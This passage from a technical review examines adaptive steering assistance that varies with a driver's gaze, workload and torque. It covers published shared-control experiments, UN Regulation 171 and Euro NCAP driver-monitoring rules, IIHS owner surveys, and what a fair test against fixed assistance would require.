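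Marcano and colleagues nevertheless rank the adaptive system highest on safety, largely because it had the highest root-mean-square time to lane crossing. That average gives most weight to the longest times, when the car is in no danger. Readings of 10, 10, 10 and 1 seconds average 8.7 this way, while four readings of 8 seconds average 8.0, although only the first set includes a close call. The shortest times, which matter more for safety, were similar with adaptive and fixed assistance.

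With no driver input, the automation stayed within 11 cm of its path using at most 1.5 Nm, so it didn't need high authority to follow this road. Extra authority could still help hold the wheel against a driver who pulls on it while turning to the screen, but the fixed setting was enough for that too. The study tested only one fixed strength, so it can't show whether a constant setting such as 2 Nm would have kept drivers in the lane with as little conflict.

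Drivers gave the adaptive system the best overall score. They felt about as safe with it as with lane centring, which they found the most intrusive. All but one felt they had to monitor the road at least as much with the adaptive system as with lane centring, which is encouraging for a system meant to keep drivers involved.

The results are only suggestive because the study had five drivers and no statistical tests. The paper also contradicts itself, reporting that every driver left the lane at least once in manual mode but later attributing a perfect manual-driving score to a driver who never crossed the line. The automation always had the correct lane position, so drivers never had to correct it.

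### Three modes in a real car

*Evaluating Shared Control in Real-World Conditions* (2026) reports tests of the approach in a real vehicle with human drivers. The driver monitoring system triggers switches between three modes: ordinary power steering, shared control and full automation. Signals through the steering wheel indicate the current mode, a change of mode or a request to intervene.

One predictive controller produces all three modes by changing the weights in its cost calculation. In a simplified version, the controller minimises

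cost = q × (remaining error)² + r × (torque)²

Suppose the car is heading for an error of 0.5 m and each newton metre removes 0.5 m of it. With r = 0.01 and q = 0, errors cost nothing, so the best torque is zero and the driver steers alone. With q = 0.04, the best torque is 0.5 Nm, which removes half of the error and leaves the rest to the driver. With q = 50, it is almost exactly 1 Nm, and the automation does the whole job. (The 50 and the 0.01 are the weights on position and torque in the 2021 controller, and the rest is illustrative.)

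The 2021 study avoided changing the weights because finding a stable set for every level of authority would have been tedious. With three modes, engineers need only three sets and can test each one thoroughly, though they still have to check the switches between modes.

The experiments covered two use cases, presumably corresponding to the two hazards the system is meant for, driver misbehaviour and difficult road conditions. The paper's abstract reports that the system reduced the risk of leaving the lane and made drivers more attentive, but it doesn't give the number of drivers, the number of lane departures or any measurements of attention. *Results of Two Demonstrations of Holistic Solutions for Automated Vehicles* (Moertl, Ebinger and colleagues, 2024), a chapter co-written by Tecnalia researchers, describes small related trials, with twelve participants on open roads and ten on a Spanish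 test track.

The abstract mentions no condition with fixed assistance either. Without one, the tests can show that the system works in a car but not that switching modes is better than leaving the shared mode on. A signal through the wheel could make a driver look up even if the automation never steered, so a fair test of the improvement in attention would include drives with the signal alone.

### A few modes or a continuous curve

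The second Michigan formula can produce any assistance level from 0.1 to 1.9, depending on workload, gaze and torque. The driver can feel the assistance but can't easily predict it, because the same push on the wheel meets different resistance from one moment to the next. Three modes are easier to learn, because a driver who has felt the shared mode a few times knows roughly how hard it pushes, provided its strength doesn't vary much.

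Modes also make it easier to tell the driver who is steering. The Tecnalia group designed a screen for its 2021 system that showed authority as a moving bar, but had not yet used it in driving tests. A driver who is looking away from the road may not see that screen either, but can feel a signal through the wheel while holding it. In *Haptic Icons*, Sarabia, Vaca and colleagues tested such signals in driving simulators, the last of which had realistic noise and vibration. Compared with sounds, some patterns improved drivers' awareness and the transitions between modes. These signals can mark changes between three modes, but would not be useful for every small change in authority along a curve.

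A wrong camera reading also affects the two kinds of rule differently. Suppose the camera's distraction score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.1 too high. A continuous rule that raises authority in a straight line from 0 to 6 Nm always gives 0.6 Nm too much. A rule that switches from 0 to 6 Nm at a score of 0.5 gives the right torque to most drivers, but 6 Nm too much to those whose true score is between 0.4 and 0.5. If true scores are spread evenly, the average error is about the same, but the switching rule makes a few large errors instead of many small ones. The continuous rule's small errors are easier to steer against but harder to notice. The switching rule's large errors are easy to notice if a signal accompanies the switch, but a driver who is trying to avoid something may notice the extra 6 Nm too late.

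A score that hovers around the threshold would also make the system switch back and forth, signalling each time. Engineers can prevent this by requiring the score to stay past the threshold for, say, a second before the mode changes. At 85 km/h, the car would travel 24 metres without help in that second, and the assistance would arrive halfway through a two-second glance.

A curve loses much of its advantage when the driver monitor's output is binary, because the assistance still jumps between two values.

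Separate evidence supports smooth changes in authority. In *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* (Marcano, Tango and colleagues, 2022), 13 people overtook a truck in a simulator on a road with oncoming traffic. The baseline was like many current driver-assistance systems. It steered until the driver applied more than 3 Nm, then switched off until the driver pressed a button. In the shared-control version, authority varied with the car's position, its sideways movement and the distance to oncoming traffic. The automation yielded when there was time to pass, steered the driver back when there wasn't, and took over again by itself once the car returned to its lane.

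The shared version did better on safety and acceptance, which Marcano and colleagues attribute partly to its longer and smoother transitions. But the baseline gave no help during the overtaking, and only the shared version had a display suggesting when to overtake. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of smooth transitions from that of collision avoidance. With the 3 Nm switch, a driver who pushes hard enough always gets full control, which the shared version doesn't guarantee. If the shared system wrongly detected an oncoming car when the driver was halfway past the truck, it would steer the car towards the truck.

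### What a real car adds

Unlike a simulator's steering motor, a car's power steering may not apply the torque the software requests. *Development of an automated steering system for shared control applications* (Rodríguez Arozamena, 2022) describes a fast torque controller for power steering, built because not every car used in automated-driving research has suitable hardware. The 2022 overtaking study lists the requirements as torque peaks above 5 Nm, an update every 1 to 10 milliseconds and adjustable damping. Running the predictive controller in a real car tests whether the controller can meet these requirements on real tyres and road surfaces, and whether the camera works in daylight and while the driver's head moves with the car.

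Drivers may look away from the road for shorter periods in a real car than in a simulator because a mistake could hurt them. Lane departures should then be rarer, so a study would need more driving to measure a reduction. Researchers also can't safely ask people to look away until the car leaves its lane, or let the automation steer towards a hazard while the driver isn't looking.

Those failures matter most for a system that gives the automation more control when the driver looks away, because a driver in the fully automated mode is least likely to notice that the camera or the lane detection is wrong. Drivers may also learn that they can hand over the steering by looking at a phone, which a short trial would miss. These problems are safer to study in a simulator. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) exposed 24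 drivers to automation that failed without warning, under shared control and under traded control. Repeating that test with a driver camera setting the mode would show how quickly distracted drivers recover when the automation steering for them fails.

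## What production cars and safety rules do when the driver looks away

The second Michigan design and the Tecnalia system both give the automation more force when the driver's eyes leave the road. Cars on sale mostly warn the driver instead, repeat the warning more insistently and, if nothing changes, come to a stop. Some then disable the assistance for a while. Since January 2026, Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, has also given credit to cars that brake or correct their lane position sooner when the driver is distracted.

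### From a warning to a safe stop

The main international rules are in UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that steer and control speed at the same time while the driver remains responsible (Level 2 automation). The original version (*UN Regulation No 171*, 2024) took effect on 22 September 2024. An amended version (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h. It became binding on 26 September 2025, according to the United Nations (2025). Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that BMW was the first manufacturer in Germany, and possibly the world, to win approval for a hands-off system under the regulation.

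Both versions require the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. A driver counts as visually disengaged when looking away from every area that matters for driving at that moment, and the dashboard is not one of those areas. A look back counts only if it lasts at least 0.2 seconds. The table shows the latest time each step can come if the driver never looks back, with the distance travelled at 130 km/h.

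| Step | Hands-on system | Distance | Hands-off system at 130 km/h | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to look at the road | 5 s | 181 m | 3.5 s | 126 m |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 289 m | 6.5 s | 235 m |
| Instruction to take over the steering | 13 s | 469 m | 11.5 s | 415 m |
| Car begins a safe stop | 18 s | 650 m | 16.5 s | 596 m |

Manufacturers may warn sooner or skip steps. The limit for hands-on systems is 5 seconds at every speed above 10 km/h. For hands-off systems, it is 5 seconds up to 60 km/h, then falls linearly to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h (4.1 seconds at 100 km/h).

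The amended version also covers drivers who look up just long enough to silence the warning. If the driver looks back after a request and then away again for at least one second within the next two seconds, the car must repeat the request immediately. A hands-off system must also issue a request when the driver's gaze has not moved for a significant time, which may catch a driver who stares ahead without taking anything in.

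Requests to hold the wheel follow a separate sequence. A hands-on system must prompt the driver after 5 seconds with no hands on the wheel, or after 10 seconds if the driver is watching the road. The stronger request follows within 10 seconds, and the safe stop begins within another 10 seconds.

The older rules, in UN Regulation 79, act more slowly than those in Regulation 171. According to *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use* (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023), a review for the UK's transport department, the car shows a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and adds a sound after another 15. After 30 more, the assisted steering switches off, even if the driver is still not holding the wheel. Regulation 171 replaces this switch-off with a controlled stop.

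Regulation 171 requires an active system to keep the car in its lane, within limits the manufacturer declares, and makes no exception for a driver who is looking elsewhere. The system therefore keeps steering until the stop begins, but the driver gets no extra force on the wheel. The system may not begin a lane change or other manoeuvre when it detects that the driver is disengaged.

If a driver's inattention triggers more than one safe stop, the manufacturer must block the assistance system until the next time the car starts. The driver loses lane centring but keeps automatic emergency braking and either a lane departure warning or a system that prevents departures, which the regulation requires on any car with such an assistance system.

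### Credit for linking gaze to assistance

The European Union's General Safety Regulation (2019) requires a distraction warning in new cars, whether or not they have lane centring. Carsten and colleagues quote the system's purpose as helping the driver pay attention and warning "when he or she is distracted". A separate drowsiness warning counts how often the car strays from the lane centre. Since July 2024, the EU has also required emergency lane keeping, which warns of a drift and corrects it, on all new cars and vans. The definitions do not connect the distraction warning, which responds to the driver, with the emergency steering, which responds to the car's position.

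Euro NCAP does connect them. In Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), a car earns points for detecting distraction and for what it does next. The protocol defines the states by time:

| Driver state | Definition |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
| Short distraction | Looks away adding up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
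| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more |
| Unresponsive | No look back within 3 seconds of a distraction warning, or eyes closed for 6 seconds or more |

Phone use is a separate kind of short distraction, so five two-second glances at a phone in half a minute would count as short distraction. None of those glances would trigger a request under Regulation 171's 5-second limit.

Of the 15 points for distraction and phone use, 5.5 are for warnings and 9.5 are for interventions, which the protocol calls changes in sensitivity. Forward support, worth 7.6 points, requires collision warnings or automatic braking to trigger at least 0.2 seconds earlier for a distracted driver than for an attentive one, which is 5.6 metres at 100 km/h. The car must make this change within one second of the driver looking away, well before it classifies the driver as distracted.

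Lane support is worth only 1.9 points. To earn them, a car must prevent lane departures when the driver is distracted and be less sensitive, or not intervene at all, when the driver is attentive. An attentive driver who crosses the line to pass a cyclist should therefore meet little or no resistance, unlike under the Delft rule.

The change in sensitivity lasts at least one second after the driver looks back from a short glance, and at least two seconds after a longer distraction ends. A driver who looks up, sees a cyclist and swerves at once could therefore still trigger a lane correction. Drivers can't restore the normal sensitivity themselves.

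The protocol goes further for a sleeping driver: a car can earn credit by turning on lane centring and adaptive cruise control together. Of these rules, this one comes closest to the research designs, because steering assistance goes from off to full strength based on camera evidence. Regulation 171 allows a system to turn on only when the driver deliberately activates it, so a manufacturer would probably need to get the automatic version approved as an emergency function.

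Euro NCAP also allows a car that intervenes to suppress distraction warnings until the next journey once the driver has acknowledged the first one. The interventions continue. This spares drivers repeated alarms that might lead them to switch the system off, but a driver who texts for an hour may hear one warning at the start and then get only interventions without warnings.

### Does any production car vary its steering torque with the driver's state?

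None of these rules requires a car to vary its steering torque continuously with the driver's gaze, workload or drowsiness, and neither Euro NCAP's protocols nor the safety institute reports discussed below describe a production car that does. There is no public evidence that any car on sale does this, though a manufacturer might have built one without advertising it. Euro NCAP gives its lane credit for changing when the car intervenes, which need not change how much torque it applies.

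Production cars do adapt to the driver's steering. Some lane-centring systems switch off when the driver turns the wheel, which in the Michigan equation means β drops from 1 to 0. Others stay on and let the driver choose a position within the lane.

The rules would not forbid a continuous design. Regulation 171 lists driver monitoring and limits on steering output among the ways a manufacturer can keep the system controllable. It also requires that the driver can override the steering with no more than 50 newtons of force. On a wheel 38 cm across, that is 9.5 Nm, more than five times the driver's maximum of 1.7 Nm on the Michigan simulator. The Michigan assistance could therefore be much stronger and still comply. The Tecnalia simulator, however, could apply 15 Nm to a distracted driver at the lane edge, which would take about 79 newtons to overcome.

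Unreliable cameras are a more practical obstacle. Euro NCAP lets a system stop working when the driver wears dark sunglasses or rests a hand at the top of the wheel, as long as it tells the driver within ten seconds. Missing a warning for ten seconds matters less than having the wheel stiffen or slacken because the driver is wearing sunglasses. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested how systems respond when something covers the camera or the driver's face, or when the driver looks down or lets go of the wheel. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, none of the 14 systems met all the requirements, though Ford's came close.

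### Owners who can steer with the system on

The Institute has also studied whether cooperative steering, its term for lane centring that stays on while the driver steers within the lane, keeps drivers involved. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 US owners who regularly used one of four systems, about 315 for each.

| System | When the driver steers within the lane | Hands-free driving |
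|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Lane centring stays on | On some roads |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | Lane centring stays on | No |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Stops, and can resume once the driver has returned to the centre and stopped steering | On some roads |
| Tesla Autopilot | Stops until the driver turns it on again | No |

Each kind of steering design has one hands-free system and one hands-on system, so a difference between the two pairs is unlikely to come from hands-free driving alone. (Newer versions of ProPILOT Assist allow it, but the survey excluded them.)

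IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) compares owners of cooperative systems with owners of other systems. Owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a car from their own manufacturer, with the automation on. In the first, the road was clear, and in the second, the car passed a pickup towing a trailer whose wheels were touching the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer swerved in and out of their lane before the car passed. Owners then said whether they would steer to one side of their own lane and whether they would have their hands on the wheel.

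| Video | Would steer to one side | Would keep hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely | About the same |
| Steady pickup and trailer | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Weaving pickup and trailer | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

Mueller suggests that drivers whose system switches off whenever they steer become reluctant to intervene because turning it back on is a nuisance. But most owners of each system, including Tesla's and General Motors', believed that theirs stayed on when they steered, and they would presumably have noticed if they often had to turn it back on. Mueller also suggests that the design influences drivers without their noticing, which fits the answers better but is harder to test with a questionnaire.

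The survey can't separate the effect of the steering design from that of the brand, because all the owners of a given brand had the same design and the brands also differ in other ways. Every Ford in the sample was electric, for instance, and people who like to steer may choose different cars from people who don't. The respondents also watched a video and said what they thought they would do. Real drivers may be slower to take the wheel, especially if they are looking at a phone when the pickup starts to weave.

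The survey is therefore modest evidence for keeping steering shared, and it doesn't address whether assistance should vary with the driver's state. It also didn't measure where drivers look. Euro NCAP nevertheless rewards shared steering. Its *Assisted Driving* protocol grades "driving collaboration", meaning how well a system lets the driver steer along with it. A car that offers assisted driving needs at least half marks for both driving collaboration and driver monitoring before it can earn any of the driver monitoring points described above.

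### Covering the lapse or discouraging it

The case for giving a distracted driver more steering help is that warnings don't prevent every lapse and take time to work. IIHS reports that drivers using partial automation don't always pay attention despite monitoring and reminders. Under Regulation 171, a car at 130 km/h may travel 181 metres before the first request to look back at the road, and the driver then needs to look up and react. Steering help works throughout that time, and it cut lane departures by distracted drivers on the Volvo test track.

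The argument against helping drivers who look away is that it may teach them that looking away is safe. Carsten and colleagues conclude that drivers are less attentive with continuous steering and speed assistance than without it, and that hands-off driving makes this worse. They caution that the hands-off evidence comes from North America, and that UK drivers are generally much less likely to do other things at the wheel. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes an earlier IIHS survey of about 600 owners, in which regular users were more likely to eat or text with the automation on than when driving unassisted. Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, reports that 53% of Super Cruise owners and 42% of Autopilot owners were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, compared with 12% of ProPILOT Assist owners.

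Those figures aren't evidence for lockouts either. Super Cruise and Autopilot were the two systems that locked out inattentive drivers, and about 40% of their users said the system had switched off at some point. Owners of cars with these systems were still the most inclined to treat the car as self-driving. The lockouts may have restrained drivers who would otherwise have been worse, or the systems may have attracted people who wanted to do less driving. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

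Most of this evidence concerns lane centring that helps all the time, whether or not the driver is watching. It doesn't show whether drivers would look away more often if the help increased when they did. The effect may depend on the form of the help. In the Delft simulator, drivers came to rely on strong continuous guidance but barely noticed help that came only near the lane edge, so that kind of help is unlikely to encourage them to look at a phone. The second Michigan design makes the wheel firmer at every glance away from the road, which is easier to feel and so easier to learn to rely on.

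A car can serve both aims by preventing a lane departure during the lapse, warning the driver at the same time and imposing the lockout afterwards, when the driver is paying attention again. Regulation 171 comes close to this, since it keeps steering assistance on during the warnings. Regulation 79 eventually withdraws the assistance from a driver who has not responded for a minute, which is the weakness that critics of warnings point to. Euro NCAP has the opposite weakness because it allows cars to drop repeated warnings.

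Neither approach solves the problem of drivers who look at the road while thinking about something else. Regulation 171's introduction acknowledges that monitoring can't directly assess this kind of distraction. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, makes it a central objection to new UN rules in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The rules let the car begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on it elsewhere. UN delegates adopted them in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*.

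Regulators have little data to settle the argument. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reproduces the record of a January 2026 meeting where China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the regulation's earlier versions before extending them. Norway's representative raised a similar question. The head of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in previous ones, and the chair said that safety data from any delegation would be welcome. ETSC points out that the EU has no central agency to monitor crashes involving these systems, while manufacturers in the United States must report them to the federal regulator.

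## What a fair test against fixed assistance needs

Experiments on adaptive steering assistance mostly report how much force drivers applied to the steering wheel and how close they stayed to the lane centre. Neither measure shows that one scheme is safer than another. Most comparisons also used a fixed assistance level that was not chosen to be a strong baseline.

### Why the usual measures don't establish safety

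Driver torque falls almost by construction when the assistance level β falls. If the automation pushes the wheel the wrong way with 1 Nm, lowering β to 0.5 halves the torque the driver needs to resist it, whatever caused β to fall.

Torque also falls when the assistance gets stronger and the driver agrees with it, because the motor does more of the turning. Wang and colleagues took the lower torque under their grip-based guidance as confirmation that it was more effective than fixed guidance, but the grip-based guidance was also much stronger. Lower driver torque was therefore treated as a benefit of weaker assistance in Michigan and of stronger assistance in Tokyo.

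Lower torque doesn't reliably mean driving feels easier. In the Delft experiment with 32 drivers, torque and workload ratings had a correlation of .55 when people drove without guidance. With guidance, the four correlations lay between −.17 and .25, and any of them could have been due to chance.

Lane-keeping error is a more plausible safety measure, since cars that leave their lanes can crash. Drivers who are more likely to crash also tend to have less stable lateral control on urban interstates. But this is a difference between drivers, so it doesn't show that bringing one driver 5 cm closer to the lane centre makes that driver less likely to crash.

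A car's average distance from the lane centre doesn't show how often it leaves the lane. Suppose a car has 0.9 m to spare on each side and its position varies around the lane centre in a bell-shaped pattern. With a standard deviation of 0.25 m, it spends about one second an hour over the line. With 0.35 m, it spends about 36 seconds. A car that stays steadily 0.3 m off centre never crosses the line. Distracted drivers probably make more large errors than a bell curve predicts, so an experimenter should count departures directly.

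An adaptive scheme tested in one laboratory's simulator also can't be ranked against a fixed scheme tested in another's. *How standard deviation of lane position is affected by driving environment* (2026), which pools data from 29 studies, notes that published figures for normal weaving are inconsistent.

A fair test also needs to last long enough for drivers to form habits, such as looking at a phone whenever the wheel firms up. The Michigan students drove tracks lasting a few minutes, and the people in Marcano and colleagues' overtaking study spent about ten minutes with each system, which is too short. By contrast, AAA (2020), the American motoring organisation, describes two sets of recordings of drivers using steering and speed assistance on real roads, one covering a year in the participants' own cars and the other a month in a car the researchers lent them.

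A fair test should also let drivers choose their speed. *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* points out that most experiments on steering guidance held speed constant, so drivers could not respond to the help by going faster. Weng found that raising the speed limit increased lane-keeping error far more than adaptive assistance ever reduced it. If steering assistance leads people to drive even slightly faster, the added error could cancel its benefit.

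### The fixed level has to be a good one

Michigan's fixed baseline, β = 1, is a sensible engineering choice but a poor comparison when the automation is 1 m off the correct line for the whole drive. A fixed β of 0.5 would give a driver about as much relief as the first adaptive design does at moderate workload, without sensors or a formula.

A low fixed level of assistance is less able to hold the car when nobody is steering. In a simple spring model, the distance that a steady crosswind pushes an unattended car off its path is inversely proportional to β. The table is based on an assumed distance of 0.10 m at β = 1.

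| Scheme | Torque to hold off 1 Nm of wrong steering | Drift with nobody steering |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, β = 0.25 | 0.25 Nm | 0.40 m |
| Fixed, β = 0.5 | 0.50 Nm | 0.20 m |
| Fixed, β = 1 | 1.00 Nm | 0.10 m |
| First Michigan design, moderate workload | 0.53 Nm | 0.10 m |

The case for adaptation is that it appears to avoid the trade-off between the two columns that every fixed level makes. To show that it does, an experiment has to measure the quantities in both columns with the same drivers and include several fixed levels. If it compares the adaptive design only with β = 1, and only on the first column, almost any softer wheel will look like an improvement.

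The best fixed level also depends on how often the automation is wrong. The lowest level will tend to perform best when the automation is always wrong, as in the 12-person Michigan experiment, and the highest when it is always right, as in the Tokyo experiments. A fair test needs a realistic mixture of mostly correct steering and occasional errors, and the experimenters should set that mixture before they tune anything.

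Tuning should use different drivers from the final test, because picking the best of five fixed levels from the final data can favor a level that did well by chance. Designers have little published advice on tuning. According to Zwaan, the literature offers guidelines for the guidance torque but not for the stiffness around the automation's target angle, which designers usually leave constant.

### Replaying another driver's assistance

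Adaptive assistance might outperform even a well-chosen fixed level because it varies, or because it is weaker on average, rather than because it follows the driver. To find out, an experimenter can record β throughout one person's adaptive drive and replay it for another driver. The second driver gets the same average, range and number of changes, but the changes don't respond to anything that driver does. Psychologists call this a yoked control.

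Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, a NASA report, ran such a test with 36 people. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross while counting high-pitched tones, and a computer did the joystick task part of the time. For 12 people, control switched between person and computer according to a brain-wave ratio that rises with mental engagement. Another 12 each received the exact sequence of switches produced by a partner in the first group, and the last 12 received a similar number of switches at random times.

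| Group | Tracking error | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|
| Switches followed own brain waves | 8.55 | 63.7 |
| Replay of a partner's switches | 11.06 | 88.0 |
| Random switches | 10.45 | 88.5 |

The control condition mattered because switching can help by itself. Prinzel and colleagues describe earlier work in which six pilots tracked better when a task switched between manual and automated control every 15 seconds than every 30 or 60. If Prinzel's team had compared their scheme only with uninterrupted manual control, they could not have separated its effect from the effect of switching.

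The result has some support from flight simulation. Haarmann, Boucsein and Schaefer (2009), in *Combining electrodermal responses and cardiovascular measures for probing adaptive automation*, found that adaptive control kept participants' skin responses, a sign of arousal, close to each person's target, while participants who received replays did not stay near theirs. But tying automation to the person doesn't always help. In two other experiments, automation that switched by itself had no significant effect on performance, and people who could summon automation with a button did worse on one task than partners who passively received the same schedule.

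Steering adds a complication that the joystick task didn't have. Drivers push hardest at obstacles, so a recording from the same track would also lower β at the obstacles for the second driver, and the replay would still carry information about the road. An experimenter can therefore run two replays, one from the same track and one from a track with obstacles in different places. If the adaptive scheme beats only the second, most of its benefit comes from information about where the obstacles are, which a map or a forward camera could supply.

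Fixing assistance at the adaptive drive's average is an easier control to run, but a cruder one. If β is 1 for nine-tenths of a drive and 0.1 for the rest, it averages 0.91, and a driver who meets an obstacle with β fixed at 0.91 gets almost no relief. Zwaan's experiment came close to including this control by accident, because on wide stretches the adaptive stiffness averaged barely more than the low fixed setting.

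All of this belongs in a simulator. A replay may weaken the steering at the moment a distracted driver depends on it.

### Removing one signal at a time

A replay tests whether the link to the driver matters as a whole. Finding out which signals matter requires removing them. With workload, gaze and torque there are eight possible versions, from all three signals to none. Running all eight is worthwhile because the signals overlap. In the second Michigan design, workload and the eyes-on-road fraction come from the same glances, so removing either one might change little while removing both changed a lot. An experimenter who removed them only one at a time would then wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

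Removing a signal means replacing it with a constant, and the choice of constant can change the test's result. Weng's torque-only version assumed moderate workload, but assuming overload would have turned it into fixed assistance. The average workload of a separate group of drivers is a more neutral choice. The designers should also retune the remaining constants, since a formula built for three inputs is unlikely to work well with two.

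It is also useful to test the controller with the actual task difficulty instead of an estimate of workload. Experimenters can do this in a simulator because they know when the driver is doing the hard version of a task. If adaptive assistance still doesn't beat fixed assistance, a better eye tracker won't help.

Gaze may add less than designers expect. Recordings from real roads and a simulator show that visually distracted drivers often begin to correct a drift before they look back, so their peripheral vision must give them enough information to start steering. A driver with an eyes-on-road fraction of zero may therefore still be steering to stay in the lane.

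### A loop between the wheel and the eyes

The assistance can also change where the driver looks, and removing signals won't reveal this problem. If a firmer wheel leads a driver to look away more, and looking away makes the wheel firmer, the controller is partly responding to its own effect on the driver.

*Where We Look When We Drive* (Mars and Navarro, 2012) provides the most direct early evidence. Seventeen people drove a simulated winding road, steering for four laps and leaving the steering to automation for four. They kept their hands on the wheel throughout, and occasional obstacles gave them a reason to keep watching. When they steered, they spent 72.2% of the time in bends looking within 5 degrees of the tangent point, where the inside edge of the bend seems to reverse direction, compared with 67.5% when the automation steered. Glances far towards the exit of the bend rose by about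 two percentage points under automation.

So the drivers looked further ahead but kept their eyes on the road. An eyes-on-road measure would hardly have changed, and the small shift may have been useful, since Mars and Navarro suggest that drivers were searching for obstacles earlier. An estimator that infers workload from gaze path could still misread the shift, because the eyes moved differently when the driver had less to do. The study doesn't show how drivers behave while using a phone, and its automation did all the steering instead of sharing it with the driver.

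Later work followed drivers for longer. Miller (2018), in *Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems*, had 30 people drive manually for about 40 minutes, with active lane keeping for 80 minutes, and then manually again for 40 minutes, spread over three days. Another 18 drove manually throughout. Both groups did tasks on an in-car screen during most of the drives. Drivers came to rely on the system and did worse once it was removed, and the decline was largest among those who trusted it most. Those drivers also had riskier habits to begin with, so trust may not have caused the decline. U.S. DOT's *Study Assessed the Effects of Adaptation to Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) describes a similar approach, with eye-glance and driving data from four simulator sessions.

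Whether a loop settles or runs away depends on how strongly the driver responds. Suppose a driver looks at the road 60% of the time at β = 1, and that each unit added to β lowers this fraction by k. Then

e = 0.6 − k × increment

where the increment comes from the second Michigan formula and itself depends on e. Repeating the calculation until it stops changing gives the fraction where the driver ends up.

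| Driver's response, k | Eyes-on-road fraction, moderate workload | Eyes-on-road fraction, overload |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.46 | Falls to 0 |

In the bottom right cell, each round of extra assistance draws the driver's eyes off the road by more than the last, until the driver isn't looking at all and β has reached its maximum. This is more likely because the formula gets steeper as the driver watches the road less. When an overloaded driver looks at the road one percentage point less, β rises by 0.002 if the driver was watching almost all the time, but by 0.023 if the driver was hardly watching. The loop could therefore be harmless for attentive drivers but escalate for those who already watch the road too little.

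Nobody has measured k, the slope of the eyes-on-road fraction against β, for steering assistance. A trial of several fixed levels of assistance would also measure k if it gave drivers something tempting to look at and recorded their gaze over several weeks.

Assistance that responds to workload also changes it, and this feedback can be stabilising or reinforcing. Extra help for an overloaded driver lowers the load, which reduces the help, so the system settles. Extra help for a bored driver also lowers the load, which brings still more help. Prinzel and colleagues tested a stabilising version that automated the task when engagement was high and a reinforcing version that automated it when engagement was low. In the group whose brain waves controlled the switching, tracking error was roughly 6 in the stabilising version and 11 in the reinforcing one, and workload was roughly 43 and 84. These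 figures are worked back from the published averages and test statistics. In the reinforcing version, following the person's state was no better than using a replayed switching pattern.

A gaze rule creates a reinforcing loop, because it gives the most help to drivers who have disengaged. A designer can't just reverse the rule, since returning control to someone reading a message could run the car off the road, but capping the extra assistance and warning the driver would both counteract the loop.

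Veltman and Jansen (2006) argue in *The role of operator state assessment in adaptive automation* that tying automation directly to an operator's state is unlikely to work, because the person is adapting to the task while the machine adapts to the person. They recorded heart rate, breathing and blinking in Dutch navy operators during simulated missions, and none of these followed the changes in difficulty, which may be because the changes were small. Their general argument seems too strong given the NASA result, but it is a good reason to measure the loop between person and machine before trusting it.

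### Failures at the worst moment

The most important case to test is automation that suddenly goes wrong after being right for a long time, while the controller classifies the driver as overloaded. The Michigan experiments didn't cover this because their bias was present from the start.

The formulas predict that an overloaded driver gets no relief from the first Michigan design and may face nearly twice the normal resistance under the second, whereas a fixed β of 0.5 halves the normal resistance. The test is worth running because the adaptive schemes should at best match fixed assistance at β = 1 on it and do worse than a weaker fixed setting.

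Such a failure surprises a driver only once, so an experimenter can stage just one per person, at the end of the last drive. Each person then gives a single yes-or-no result, whether the car left the lane. If 60% of drivers leave the lane under one scheme and 40% under the other, a study needs about 95 people per scheme for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues had eight per group when they staged a false swerve, enough to detect only a large effect. Measuring how far the car strayed takes fewer people. With a spread of 0.25 m between drivers, about what Delft found after its strongest guidance shut down, 25 people per scheme would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 m. Collisions should count as results, unlike in the Michigan experiments that restarted the drive after one.

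Some failures can be found before testing with people. Mbanisi and colleagues' body model has relaxed and tense arm settings, and running each controller against both would weed out assistance that no driver could overcome. But the model doesn't reproduce the delayed reactions of a driver who is reading a text, so testing those requires human drivers.

Shutting off the assistance is a separate test, and the Delft experiment provides the clearest numbers on it. Each drive had two matching bends, one early on with the guidance working and one just after the guidance stopped.

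| Measure | Unaided, early bend | Unaided, later bend | Strong guidance, working | Strong guidance, just stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest distance from lane centre | 0.44 m | 0.46 m | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |
| Shortest time to lane crossing | 5.1 s | 5.2 s | 6.7 s | 3.7 s |
| Average speed of wheel movement | 3.5 degrees/s | 3.5 degrees/s | 2.0 degrees/s | 5.1 degrees/s |

The disturbance was brief. Drivers who had been pushing against the guidance strayed further towards the inside of the bend once it stopped (a correlation of about .55). The experimenters had told everyone beforehand that the system might shut down, so unwarned drivers could well do worse.

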